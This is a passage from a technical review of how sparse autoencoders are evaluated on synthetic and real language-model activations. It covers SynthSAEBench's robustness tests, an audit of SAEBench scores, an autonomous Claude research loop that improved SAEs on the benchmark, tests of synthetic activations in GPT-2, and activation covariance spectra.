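The trade-off between precision and recall follows almost entirely from arithmetic. About 25 of the benchmark's 34 active features per sample are among the 4,096 most frequent, which are roughly the ones that an SAE with 4,096 latents can represent. With an L0 of 15, such an SAE can detect at most 15 of those 25, so its recall over all firings can't exceed 60%. With an L0 of 45, at least 20 of its 45 firings must be false positives, so its precision can't exceed 56%. Similar limits apply to any data, realistic or not, once L0 is far enough below or above the true number of active features.

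Three other results also owe much to how the methods work. Supervised probes learn from the correct labels, which SAEs never receive. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses each latent to reduce the error that remains, so it ought to reconstruct well on most data. And a Matryoshka SAE has to make its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents reconstruct the input on their own, which competes with reconstructing it well with all 4,096. (The cost isn't inevitable. On Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data, Matryoshka explained as much variance as the other designs.)

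BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have the same kind of encoder and decoder and differ mainly in the rule that sets which latents stay active, so a near tie isn't surprising. The tie also depends partly on tuning, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted some of JumpReLU's settings, such as its initial threshold, to make it perform better on synthetic data.

The remaining result, Matryoshka's lead in latent quality, is the most informative of the five because the design doesn't guarantee it. But it depends on how researchers train the SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, Matryoshka matched the true features worst with both 20 and 100 active latents. With 100, its average best-match cosine was 0.38, against 0.83 for TopK. Its explained variance was also the lowest in both cases, which fits the first pattern. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were almost equal with 100 active latents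 (0.49 and 0.50) but not with 20. So two of the five patterns held only partly on the data that are supposed to reproduce them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how far their own results depend on the generator by changing one group of settings at a time and training SAEs on the new data:

| Setting | Values tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of correlations | 0 to 0.25 | Explained variance rises for every design except Matryoshka; F1 falls slightly |
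| Rank of correlations | 1 to 100 | Almost none |
| Firing frequencies | All scaled by a common factor, such as one half | Broadly the same order of designs |
| Standard deviation of magnitudes | 0.5 to 10 | MCC rises and F1 falls for every design; L1 has the best MCC at the high end |
| Hierarchy | Two children per parent, six levels below the root | The same order of designs |
| Number of dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | Explained variance falls with crowding, except for Matching Pursuit, where it rises |

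Throughout the first five tests, Matryoshka generally had the best latents and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction. This helps anyone choosing between these designs, because the choice doesn't seem to depend on getting the settings exactly right. But it also weakens the argument from realism. If Matryoshka leads whether the correlation strength is 0 or 0.25, its lead on a language model gives no reason to prefer one value over the other, because in Steele and Werndl's Bayesian terms, evidence that is equally probable under two settings doesn't favour either.

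The exception for L1 SAEs shows what useful evidence would look like. L1 has the best MCC only when magnitudes vary widely, so a language model on which Matryoshka leads probably doesn't have such extreme variation. This rules out very little, because the standard deviation at which L1 leads, 10, is about twice the mean magnitude. At that value, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero. The benchmark still counts these features as firing although they add nothing to the activations, which caps recall at about two thirds and would explain part of the fall in F1.

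The tests also omit some of the most important changes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper but report no version without one. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption, which comes from hierarchy, so a generator with many hierarchies favours them. If removing the hierarchy eliminated their lead, the first pattern would be evidence that language models have hierarchical features, but if the lead remained, we could infer nothing about hierarchy from the pattern.

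The size of an effect could be more informative than its direction. Matching Pursuit's advantage in reconstruction grows with superposition, so measuring that advantage on a language model might help narrow down how much superposition the model has, although other settings would affect it too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building synthetic data under rival hypotheses, such as features that form curved surfaces, and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. That would test whether the linear generator matches language models better than an alternative does. The five patterns can't show this because they involve only one kind of generator.

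### Which patterns did the builders know about in advance?

The SynthSAEBench team already knew of all five behaviours. SAEBench, which Chanin co-wrote, appeared in March 2025, eleven months before SynthSAEBench. He had also trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on language models in 2025 and helped to document the trade-off between precision and recall. Earlier papers had reported the gap between SAEs and probes and the strong performance of BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

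The builders included hierarchy and correlation in the generator partly because SAEs struggle with both. When the SAEs then fall short of the probes, that is close to the result they designed the benchmark to show. This doesn't mean they adjusted the generator until the patterns appeared, and they don't report doing so.

A stronger test would be to find a result on synthetic data first and then confirm it on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report one candidate result. As they reduced the number of dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its F1 and MCC fell. They infer that the SAE uses accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features, and they suspect that more elaborate encoders generally carry this risk.

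*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct better than ordinary designs but classify texts less well when only a few latents are available, and take much longer to train. Chanin saw the same pattern in 2025. This agreement doesn't confirm the explanation for the pattern, because nobody can change the amount of superposition in a finished language model while keeping everything else the same.

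### Judging SAEBench with the generator

Chanin later used SynthSAEBench to check SAEBench itself. This is partly circular, because the case for the generator's realism rests partly on its agreement with SAEBench, and the audit then uses the generator to judge SAEBench's scores. If a score fails the test, either the score is bad or the generator lacks something the score depends on.

The audit covers 35 SAEs, one for each of the five designs at seven values of L0. Chanin added three deliberately bad SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, as well as the "perfect oracle", which holds the 4,096 most frequent true features. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests:

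- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a feature, or a combination such as "feature 12 or feature 123", from a few latents.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for detecting one feature and checks whether the damage is confined to that feature. The test uses groups of four siblings from the hierarchy.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male. It then switches off the latents linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

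For TPP and SCR, the researcher has to choose how many latents to switch off, usually 10. The following rank correlations show how closely each score tracked the SAEs' true quality. A value of 1 would mean the score ranked all 35 SAEs correctly.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
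| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but its accuracies on single features were near-perfect, so it has little room to separate good SAEs from very good ones. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to MCC. It tracked MCC better (+0.42) on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which the SAEs weren't expected to have learned. SCR at its usual setting ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable in the table.

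Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the generator, and here the settings made a large difference. These correlations with MCC include the oracle and the three bad SAEs:

| Generator | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents | Sparse probing of features the SAE shouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.64 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Frequencies halved | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.13 |
| Frequencies 1.5 times as high | +0.13 | +0.77 | +0.73 |
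| Spread of magnitudes 2.5 times as large | +0.64 | +0.75 | +0.67 |

TPP looks poor on the standard data but fairly good on all three variants. SCR looks much worse when features fire more often. If sparse probing measures only what an SAE has learned, the last column should stay near zero, but it does so only when features are rare. The broad order of SAE designs may stay the same when the generator changes, but these judgements of the scores don't clearly hold. A researcher who uses the generator to judge scores therefore needs to know roughly how often real features fire.

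The evidence from the variants is limited, however, because each has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. SCR's correlation for the five trained SAEs ranges from −0.10 to +0.90 across the variants, and Chanin argues that noise from the choice of tasks can't explain a range that wide. But a rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could explain much of that range. The oracle and the bad SAEs also make up four of the nine SAEs in each variant, compared with four of 39 in the standard set. Since these four are unusually easy to rank, they may have raised TPP's correlations on the variants.

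The case against TPP and SCR also draws on tests with a real language model. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more latents switched off, TPP fell during training for all four. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting. Something is wrong with the scores unless training makes SAEs worse, and the steadily improving reconstruction gives no reason to think it does.

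Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B complicates the good result for sparse probing. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent fired as before but had the wrong direction. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because the test uses only the latents' firings. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. So sparse probing tracks MCC, which measures directions, only as long as SAEs with good firings also have good directions. That seems to hold for the 35 ordinary SAEs, but a new design could have good firings and bad directions, and its sparse probing score wouldn't show the problem.

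Chanin says that passing his checks does not guarantee that a score is correct on language models, and that it remains open whether the results hold for other kinds of synthetic data.

### Improving SAEs on the benchmark

If results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models, an SAE that does better on the benchmark should also do better on language models. One of the benchmark's two authors tried this in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. He left Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, to work in a loop on improving SAEs on SynthSAEBench. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. He occasionally edited the list of ideas.

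The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The author estimates that an SAE of this width can't get much above 0.87, the score he got by training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true firings. These gains support the benchmark's central claim that the design of SAEs, not the form of the data, limited their scores.

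The final SAE combined five changes to a Matryoshka SAE. Four of them were starting training with a higher L0 and gradually lowering it, limiting how the nested groups of latents influenced one another during training, sorting latents by firing frequency before forming the groups, and giving slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructed badly. Claude came up with the last of these on its own by adapting a published method, but its effect was very small. The other three came from the author's suggestions or from options already in his code.

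The change that impressed the author most was a new encoder, which Claude based on a 2010 paper about a method called LISTA. An ordinary encoder computes its latents in one step. Claude's version then checks the result and corrects it once:

h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, a = BatchTopK(h), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

h′ = h + 0.3 · W_enc(x − x̂), a′ = BatchTopK(h′)

The second line passes the reconstruction error back through the encoder, adds 30% of the result to the first estimate, and chooses the active latents again. The vector (6, 4, 0) shows why this can help. Suppose that both matrices hold the five true directions, that the constant terms are zero, and that two latents may fire:

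| Method | "Plural noun" | "Legal text" | Length of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary encoder | 6 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| With one correction | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Matching Pursuit | 1.9 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

The ordinary encoder counts the overlap between the two directions twice, and the correction removes some of the excess. Matching Pursuit leaves the smallest error, but its strengths are further from the true ones overall than those of the corrected encoder. A trained encoder would learn to compensate for some of the overlap, so the real differences would be smaller. Similarly, in Claude's experiments, using more than three corrections, or letting the SAE learn the size of the correction, raised explained variance but made the latents match the true features less well.

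It is unclear whether any of this helps on language models. In the author's tests on SAEBench, the encoder with a correction of 0.3 "seems to break", and he couldn't tell the effect of smaller corrections from noise. He is almost certain that sorting latents by frequency helps, but hasn't shown it. Properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing, because each design needs several training runs at several values of L0 and the scores often disagree.

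The audit suggests that this difficulty is general. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, three times each, and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measure reconstruction or how many latents are in use. SAEBench could therefore miss a real but modest improvement, so most of Claude's changes may still work. Noise is less likely to explain the encoder's failure at its best synthetic setting.

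The author suspects that Claude "hill-climbed a bit too much on that specific model". Details such as the 0.3 probably suit this generator's particular mix of crowding, frequencies and magnitudes. Claude can't have memorised the samples, since the generator keeps producing new ones, and the gain of 0.09 in F1 is far larger than the differences between training runs, which are too small to see in most of the benchmark's plots. The benchmark's robustness tests don't rule out a poor fit to other data, because they varied the data's properties for five existing designs, whereas Claude kept those properties fixed and searched for a design that suited them.

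In the comments, another researcher reports reaching an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a group of Claude agents. After encoding, their method checks each active latent and switches it off if the reconstruction would be no worse without it, which removes about a third of them. This score is higher than the probes' mean of 0.974, so the probes' performance isn't an upper limit. Unlike a probe, which looks for one feature at a time, this method takes into account which other latents are active. The researcher hadn't tested it on SAEBench either. Another commenter proposed training the improved SAEs on versions of the generator with different correlations and frequency laws, and the author said he planned to do this next.

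Later tests of related encoders on language models have had mixed results. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Sun and colleagues added repeated corrections to SAEs whose directions were already fixed. Reconstruction improved, but classification with BatchTopK latents barely changed. A version that skips the learned encoder made feature splitting worse in one set of SAEs on Gemma, but similar methods on Pythia-160m made it easier to isolate and edit specific concepts. None of these experiments tests Claude's version, which learns its directions and corrected encoder together.

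Agents can also work on real activations from the start. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) instructs coding agents to improve SAEs on language models and requires any gain to hold across two model families, a safeguard that Claude's run on a single generator lacked. But the agents' main goal is better reconstruction at a given sparsity, and on SynthSAEBench the design that reconstructed best, Matching Pursuit, had latents that matched the true features poorly.

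## Does a language model treat activations built from autoencoder latents as its own?

The tests so far have used SAEs to judge whether synthetic data are realistic. Researchers can also test this with a language model, by replacing one of its activations with an artificial one and observing how the later layers respond. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) did this in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using vectors assembled from an SAE's latents. The vectors built with its best method came close to real activations on one test but did no better than random points on another.

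### Plateaus and sensitive directions

The method comes from Heimersheim and Mendel's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), which argues that small errors from interference could grow from layer to layer unless the network suppresses them. If the network does suppress them, a small random change to an activation should barely affect the output, so each real activation should lie in a flat region, or plateau. A change along a feature's direction should affect the output more than a random change of the same length.

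This is because a random change is spread thinly over many features. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with any one feature by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. A random change of length 10 therefore shifts each feature by only about 0.36, while a change of length 10 along one feature's direction shifts that feature by 10. A network that responds only to shifts of at least 2, for example, would respond to the change along the feature's direction but not to the random one.

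Heimersheim and Mendel saw both effects in GPT-2 small. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the model's predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. The predictions changed almost at once when they started from a random point drawn from a distribution with realistic mean and covariance. They didn't know the features' directions, so they used the direction towards another real activation instead.

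### Five kinds of target

Giglemiani and colleagues fed GPT-2 ten-token prompts and changed only the last token's activation as it entered layer 1, the second of twelve layers. From the original activation A, they moved towards a target in 100 steps:

A(n) = A + 0.5·n·D

where D is a vector of length one pointing from A to the target. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final layer's activation had moved. This distance usually rises slowly and then jumps. They recorded the step with the steepest rise, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each kind of target:

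- **Real activations** come from GPT-2's processing of other prompts.
- **Gaussian points** come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations.
- **Random latents** replace the latents that are active in A, about 21 on average. The replacements keep the old latents' strengths.
- **Frequency-matched latents** also keep the old strengths, but each replacement is one of the ten latents closest in firing frequency to the one it replaces.
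- **Structured latents** also imitate the overlaps between latents. The researchers take 100 latents about as frequent as A's strongest latent and pick the one whose cosine with it is closest to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations. They then replace every other latent with one that has the same cosine to the new strongest latent as its predecessor had to the old one.

As they describe the last recipe, only the strongest latent is matched for frequency.

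They compared the targets using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest difference, at any step, between the share of jumps that have happened by then with real targets and the share with another kind of target. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Target | Average step of the jump | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
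| Real activations | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian points | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 50.2 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| SAE reconstructions of real activations | 41.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

(The fixed-step results for random latents and for the variant without the 0.42 rule come from a repeat of the experiment, in which frequency-matched latents scored 0.31.)

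With fixed steps, the recipes improve as they use more information about the latents. Matching frequencies and strengths leaves a clear gap of 0.28, and imitating the overlaps reduces it to 0.11. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is not simply a "bag of SAE latents", and that the relations between latents matter.

### How much of the improvement is distance?

The structured targets have another advantage: they lie closer to A than the frequency-matched ones do, and a closer target can bring the jump forward by itself. To remove this effect, the researchers repeated the test with relative steps, each covering 1% of the way to the target T:

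A(n) = (1 − n/100)·A + (n/100)·T

The structured latents then had a smaller lead over the frequency-matched ones, at 0.22 against 0.27, and random latents did slightly better than both, at 0.19. Giglemiani and colleagues write that both recipes beat random latents in this version, but their table shows the opposite. Random latents also came closer to the real values for the average step and the spread of the steps.

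The variant without the 0.42 rule keeps the overlaps between the strongest latent and the others, but no longer makes the new strongest latent resemble the old one. With fixed steps it scored 0.31, the same as frequency-matched latents in that run, so the whole improvement with fixed steps depended on the 0.42 rule, which brings the target closer to A. With relative steps, this variant scored best of all the recipes, at 0.17, but the order of 0.17, 0.19 and 0.22 means little because two samples from the same distribution can easily differ by 0.05 with 1,000 jumps per target.

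The reconstructions are better evidence that combinations matter. A reconstruction keeps the latents and strengths that the recipes start from in their original combination, and GPT-2 responded to it almost as it did to the real activation. This evidence is still limited, because a reconstruction lies near a real activation, and a model that tolerates small errors would respond normally to any vector that close.

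Another problem is that moving from A towards a target subtracts A as well as adding the target, as Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They compared this with adding the difference between two unrelated activations, which leaves A in place. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the directions that subtract A changed the predictions more. Without the subtraction, directions from real activations were hardly more sensitive than directions from Gaussian points. Heimersheim has since added a note to his earlier report saying that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions. Giglemiani and colleagues also subtracted A for all their targets, so the subtraction may explain part of their gap between real and Gaussian targets.

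### Flat regions around synthetic activations

Heimersheim's doubts don't apply to the plateaus, which Giglemiani and colleagues tested separately. This time they varied the starting point, using real activations, Gaussian points, frequency-matched latents or structured latents, and always moved towards a Gaussian point. They recorded the step at which the final layer's activation had moved by more than 20, where a later step means a flatter plateau.

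Real activations had the flattest plateaus and frequency-matched latents the steepest. Structured latents had flatter plateaus than frequency-matched ones, but only about as flat as those of Gaussian points, which contain no information from an SAE. Reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't explain most of the failure. The recipes must lose some property of real activations when they choose new latents.

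Later work on GPT-2 Large suggests that plateaus come from the network's own processing. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that they became flatter with each successive layer. Holding the outputs of the feedforward blocks constant removed the plateaus, but holding those of the attention blocks constant did not. Because plateaus sharpen with the number of layers between the change and the measurement, a test that changes activations at layer 1 and measures the effect at the last layer is demanding.

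### Which relations are missing?

Giglemiani and colleagues matched overlaps between directions, but left matching how often latents fire together to future work. Their structured activations didn't closely reproduce the overlaps found in real activations. The two properties appear to be connected in GPT-2, where latents that fire together have an average cosine of about 0.29. Random directions in 768 dimensions would average about zero. SynthSAEBench draws its directions and correlations independently of each other, so its latents that fire together don't tend to have more similar directions than other latents.

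Latent strengths in GPT-2 are also uneven. The strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent activation on average, and the second strongest for only about 10%. In SynthSAEBench, 34 features with average magnitudes between 4 and 5 share the total fairly evenly. GPT-2's dominant latent may represent the current token, which would be natural this early in the network. If so, later layers could have a different pattern.

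These figures all come from an SAE, and GPT-2's response can't show whether they describe true features, because the model receives only the summed vector. In the earlier parent-and-child example, that vector is the same under the true and the absorbed accounts.

An unrealistic response to recombined latents doesn't show that the latents are wrong, because even the true latents can produce vectors absent from the real data when a generator draws them independently. Drawing the true parent and child this way would sometimes produce (0, 1), a child without its parent. Drawing the absorbed latents independently would sometimes produce (2, 1), which counts the parent twice and is also absent from the real data.

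The experiment also covers only one small model, one early layer and the last token of very short prompts. Each recipe took the number and strengths of its latents from a real activation, although the results were the same when this was not the starting activation. A generator that had to choose these values itself could go wrong in more ways.

### Do SAE errors disturb a model more than random errors?

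A generator built from SAE latents would omit the parts of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and those parts may be especially important to the language model. Gurnee reported evidence for this in 2024, as Lee and Heimersheim recount. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2 small's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point equally far from the original, and researchers called the SAE's errors "pathological".

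Equal distance doesn't make this a fair comparison. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that the effect of changing a feedforward block's output can vary by as much as three orders of magnitude with the direction of the change. Gurnee's random points were spread equally over all directions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Language models tend to be less sensitive to changes in directions where their activations rarely vary.

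Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result, then changed the baseline. They made random errors from the difference between two unrelated real activations, or between two Gaussian points with realistic covariance, and scaled them to the same length as the SAE's error. These errors affected the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's did. The match was nearly exact at layer 6 for several values of L0, but it varied considerably between layers, which remains unexplained. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful for their size, at least in the middle of GPT-2 small.

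The same baseline weakens a common argument in favour of SAE latents. Changes along latent directions always affected the predictions more than changes in completely random directions. Whether they also had more effect than changes in the more realistic random directions depended on the SAE's design and L0. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. Since researchers choose L0, a latent's influence on the model partly reflects how they trained the SAE.

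Even reconstruction errors of ordinary harmfulness can reduce a model's performance. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that these errors can reduce it to that of a model trained with only 10% of the computing power. The errors also aren't random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the original activation. A researcher therefore can't make up for the missing part by adding random noise to a generator's output.

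Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, compared SAE reconstructions with the output of a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They trained theirs on a billion activations, without assuming that activations are sums of sparse features. They measured realism by the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, SAE reconstructions were 1.99 from real activations and the best diffusion model's samples were 0.53 from them, while two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart. The reconstructions did worse even though each one started from a real activation.

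Luo and colleagues also added some noise to real activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and used a diffusion model to restore them. Inserting the restored activations raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. They suggest that SAE reconstructions lie further outside the region that real activations occupy. But they don't report matching the two kinds of error in size, so this result doesn't settle the dispute over Gurnee's finding. The Fréchet distance would miss the differences that Giglemiani and colleagues found, because Gaussian points with the right mean and covariance would score almost perfectly.

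### Tests on newer models

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested whether a model is more sensitive to certain directions than to mixtures of them, as it should be if those directions are features. They rotated an activation towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended.

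An exponent p summarises the result. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an activation has to be pushed 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far along an even mixture of them as along either one alone, measured by the sine of the angle. At p = 2 this factor is 1, so neither direction is special. Pairs of SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B had an average p of 2.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.14 to 2.47. Random directions averaged 2.03, and directions made from the differences between randomly paired activations averaged 2.05.

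For SAE latents, the factor is about 1.04, so the mixture has to be pushed about 4% further. This effect is small, but it is absent for the random directions. The result covers only the 33 most active latents of one SAE, so it is no evidence about rare latents.

Directions that only roughly match the true features would probably pass too. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and still between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. In preliminary results, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched directly for directions with a high p and found many that didn't otherwise behave like features.

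*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared whole real activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with Gaussian points and with "shuffled" activations, made by shuffling each coordinate separately across real activations. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the relations between coordinates, much as a bag of latents keeps the latents' strengths but not their combinations.

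Real activations generally grow a little longer as they pass through a layer, while the synthetic ones often shrink. A simple threshold on this growth separated the two very well at many layers. The researchers scored the separation by the probability that a random real activation grows more than a random synthetic one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gaussian points, the best layer scored 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen, though the threshold did little better than guessing at a few of the last layers. Shuffled activations were usually even easier to detect. Over several layers, the growth of the synthetic activations gradually approached that of real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

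None of these later studies builds new activations from SAE latents, so they don't repeat Giglemiani and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. They show that matching the mean and covariance isn't enough to make an activation behave like a real one, and SynthSAEBench matches only the average length and its spread. It's less clear whether this matters for testing SAEs, because an SAE learns from the activations alone and never runs the later layers. A property that changes the language model's response therefore affects the test only if it also changes what the SAE learns.

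## What do raw activations and text frequencies reveal without a fitted dictionary?

A researcher can record a million activation vectors and compute their average length, mean, variances and higher moments, or count how often words occur in text. These measurements require neither an SAE nor a test of how a language model responds to artificial activations. Each one usually constrains a combination of a generator's settings rather than a single setting.

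### Length and mean

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of Pythia-160m's activation vectors, 28, and its standard deviation, 5. If perpendicular features fire independently, all with magnitude m, and there is no constant vector, then a sample with n active features has length m√n. Since n averages L0 with a standard deviation of about √L0, the length averages about m√L0 with a standard deviation of about m/2. Setting these equal to 28 and 5 gives m = 10 and an L0 of about 8.

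SynthSAEBench reaches the same values with 34 active features of magnitude near 4.8 because its features don't fire independently. For example, if features of magnitude 4.8 always fired in groups of four, each group would add a vector of length √4 × 4.8 = 9.6, and 34 active features would make 8.5 groups. The activation's length would again average 28, with a standard deviation of 4.8. So a few strong independent features can produce the same mean and standard deviation as many weaker ones that fire together.

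*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that activations in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to, vary mainly in direction, so their length also misses most of the variation.

The mean activation is b + Σᵢ pᵢmᵢdᵢ, the constant vector plus each feature's average contribution. When vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between two of them is roughly the squared length of the mean divided by their average squared length. Giglemiani and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.42 for activations entering layer 1 of GPT-2. I calculate at most about 0.04 from SynthSAEBench's settings, which include a constant vector of length 0.5.

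Adding a constant vector of length 18, and making the feature magnitudes somewhat smaller to keep the total length at 28, would close this gap without changing when any feature fires. We can't tell from the mean alone whether the shared part of the activations is a constant or a few features that fire on nearly every token.

### Variance can't separate frequency from magnitude

The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary along every direction. A feature that fires independently of the others with frequency p and constant magnitude m adds a variance of p(1 − p)m² along its own direction. Very different features can add the same amount:

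| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% | 4% |
| Magnitude | 10 | 5.08 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contribution to the mean | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fourth central moment | 96 | 23 |

If the two features share a direction, replacing A with B leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Their contributions to the mean differ, but a small change in b offsets the difference. The fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, distinguishes them because a rare strong feature produces larger deviations.

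The same problem affects the whole covariance spectrum, the list of variances (eigenvalues) along the matrix's principal directions, from largest to smallest. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) divide each eigenvalue by the total and measure how steeply the list falls with rank on logarithmic axes. An exponent of 1 means that the eigenvalue at rank k is proportional to 1/k. If the features are perpendicular, this spectrum could come from frequencies proportional to 1/k and equal magnitudes, or from frequencies proportional to 1/√k and magnitudes that fall as k^(−1/4).

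Superposition hides even more, because when there are more features than dimensions, the eigenvalues of the activation covariance aren't the variances of individual features. For example, if 16,384 features have equal variance and random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is only about 2.4 times the smallest.

Theory links the spectrum to text. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law, with the same exponent as the token frequencies, for the covariance of token embeddings, the vectors a model starts from. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that a layer with random weights leaves the exponent of normally distributed input almost unchanged.

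But training changes the spectrum too. Liu and colleagues trained language models to the same loss with different batch sizes, and the models' activation spectra differed systematically. Changing the random seed made much less difference. If a researcher set a generator's frequencies from the spectrum, those frequencies would partly reflect the batch size.

### Measured spectra and very large coordinates

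Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly activations use their dimensions. They take the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, and divide them by their sum to get shares qₖ. The effective rank is

exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ),

which is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of dimensions if every direction varies equally. They also kept only the directions with the largest singular values and checked how many they needed to recover 99% of the language model's performance. The results below come mainly from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions:

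| Activations | Effective rank, share of dimensions | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Dimensions needed for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| Feedforward outputs | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

They found the same contrast in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Effective ranks of 90% and 60% would correspond to exponents of about 0.7 and 1.2 if the spectra were exact power laws. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calculates that fewer than 10% of the directions hold 80% of the variance when the exponent is above about 1.2.

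These numbers do constrain a generator. The 16,384 equal features in random directions would have an effective rank of about 99%, which is too high for a residual stream and far too high for attention outputs. This mismatch could affect the test, because Wang and colleagues found that SAEs have more dead latents, which never fire, where the effective rank is low. On attention outputs, they reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by starting the latents inside the directions that vary most and using a modified optimiser.

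The figures also depend on which tokens researchers include. Wang and colleagues removed rare vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the average. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) examined the large values and found single coordinates of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it took hundreds of directions to account for as much.

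A single coordinate that is rarely active can account for most of the variance in raw activations. For example, if one coordinate equals 8,000 on one token in 1,000 and is otherwise near zero, its variance is about 64,000. If 1,500 other coordinates each have a variance of 1, this coordinate accounts for about 98% of the total.

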